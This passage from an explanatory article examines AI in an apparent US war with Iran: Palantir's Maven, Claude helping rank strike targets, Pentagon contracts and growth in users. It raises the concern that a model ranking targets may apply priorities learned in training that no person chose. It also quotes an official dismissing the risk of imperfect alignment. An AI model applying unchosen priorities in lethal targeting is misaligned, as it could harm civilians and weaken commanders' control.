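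They also predicted that armed forces using AI would become more complicated, because they would need more people to manage data and make judgements. They expected enemies to attack the data and the systems behind it. Both predictions have some support. Maven's users multiplied during the war, and according to Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, Iran has threatened to attack AI data centres if the fighting grows.

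The war also exposed a weakness in the theory. Petrol stations sell more petrol when people buy more cars, because they profit from it. Nothing guarantees that a defence ministry will supply more judgement when judgement becomes more valuable, and it could supply less. Before the war, the Pentagon had made deep cuts to its programme for preventing and investigating civilian harm. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for tools that protect civilians, so companies rarely build them.

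The theory also predates today's language models. When Claude helps to rank targets, it does something close to judgement, because a ranking reflects some view of what matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that people gave the model its priorities. Planners do set priorities in their instructions, but it is less obvious that people chose whatever priorities the model learned in training. The distinction between prediction and judgement is still useful, though officers may find it harder to draw in practice than when software only identified lorries.

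Anthony King, a British sociologist of war, reached a similar conclusion in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) after interviewing officers, officials and technology executives in the United States, Britain and Israel. He found that armed forces mostly used AI to process information for planning, targeting and cyber operations, and he saw little prospect of machines replacing commanders. He thought the largest change was organisational, with armed forces now depending on technology companies whose engineers work alongside military staffs. He called this a "military-tech complex", after President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex".

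The Iran war fits King's account well. Palantir ran the main system, Anthropic supplied the language model, and Anduril, another American company, supplied software that combined sensor data. Contractors also had a large part in earlier systems, including IBM in Igloo White, but these companies keep changing the software during the war, so an armed force cannot run it alone after delivery. King's interviewees had reasons to make these partnerships sound important. His account is also better at explaining who does the work than whether the work wins wars.

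### What the Pentagon has bought

Most of the large commitments to military AI came before the war. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025. Two months later the Pentagon raised the limit on its own Maven contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion, and that summer the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The war therefore gave officials an example to cite in support of technology they were already buying.

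They have pointed to it often. Two weeks into the war, Cooper said that AI tools were helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered in March that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own place in the department's long-term budget, which makes it much harder to cancel than an experiment.

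Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, and that he linked the increase directly to the war. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, cited the 13,000 targets in 38 days as "AI at scale" and spoke of "magic on the battlefield". Neither figure measures whether the software improved the strikes. A user may be an analyst who works in Maven all day or someone at a National Guard headquarters who has an account.

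Brennan reports that US Central Command has also used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen, and has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. If these arrangements with allies continue after the war, they will be better evidence of lasting change than the number of accounts.

The next large request is for the AI Arsenal programme. The Pentagon cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres, so Mazol wants Congress to pay for data centres that the government owns and contractors run, along with smaller units that troops can take with them. His case rested on security and a shortage of computing power and did not depend on the war, though every new Maven user adds to the demand for computing power.

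Stanley drew a less flattering lesson from the same 38 days. Speaking nearly seven months into the war with Iran, he said the department had underestimated how long wars would last, and asked whether its supply chains could support bombing at that rate for months or years. He said the Pentagon is very good at using AI for tactical tasks but not at connecting its data on logistics and purchasing. He now wants to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.
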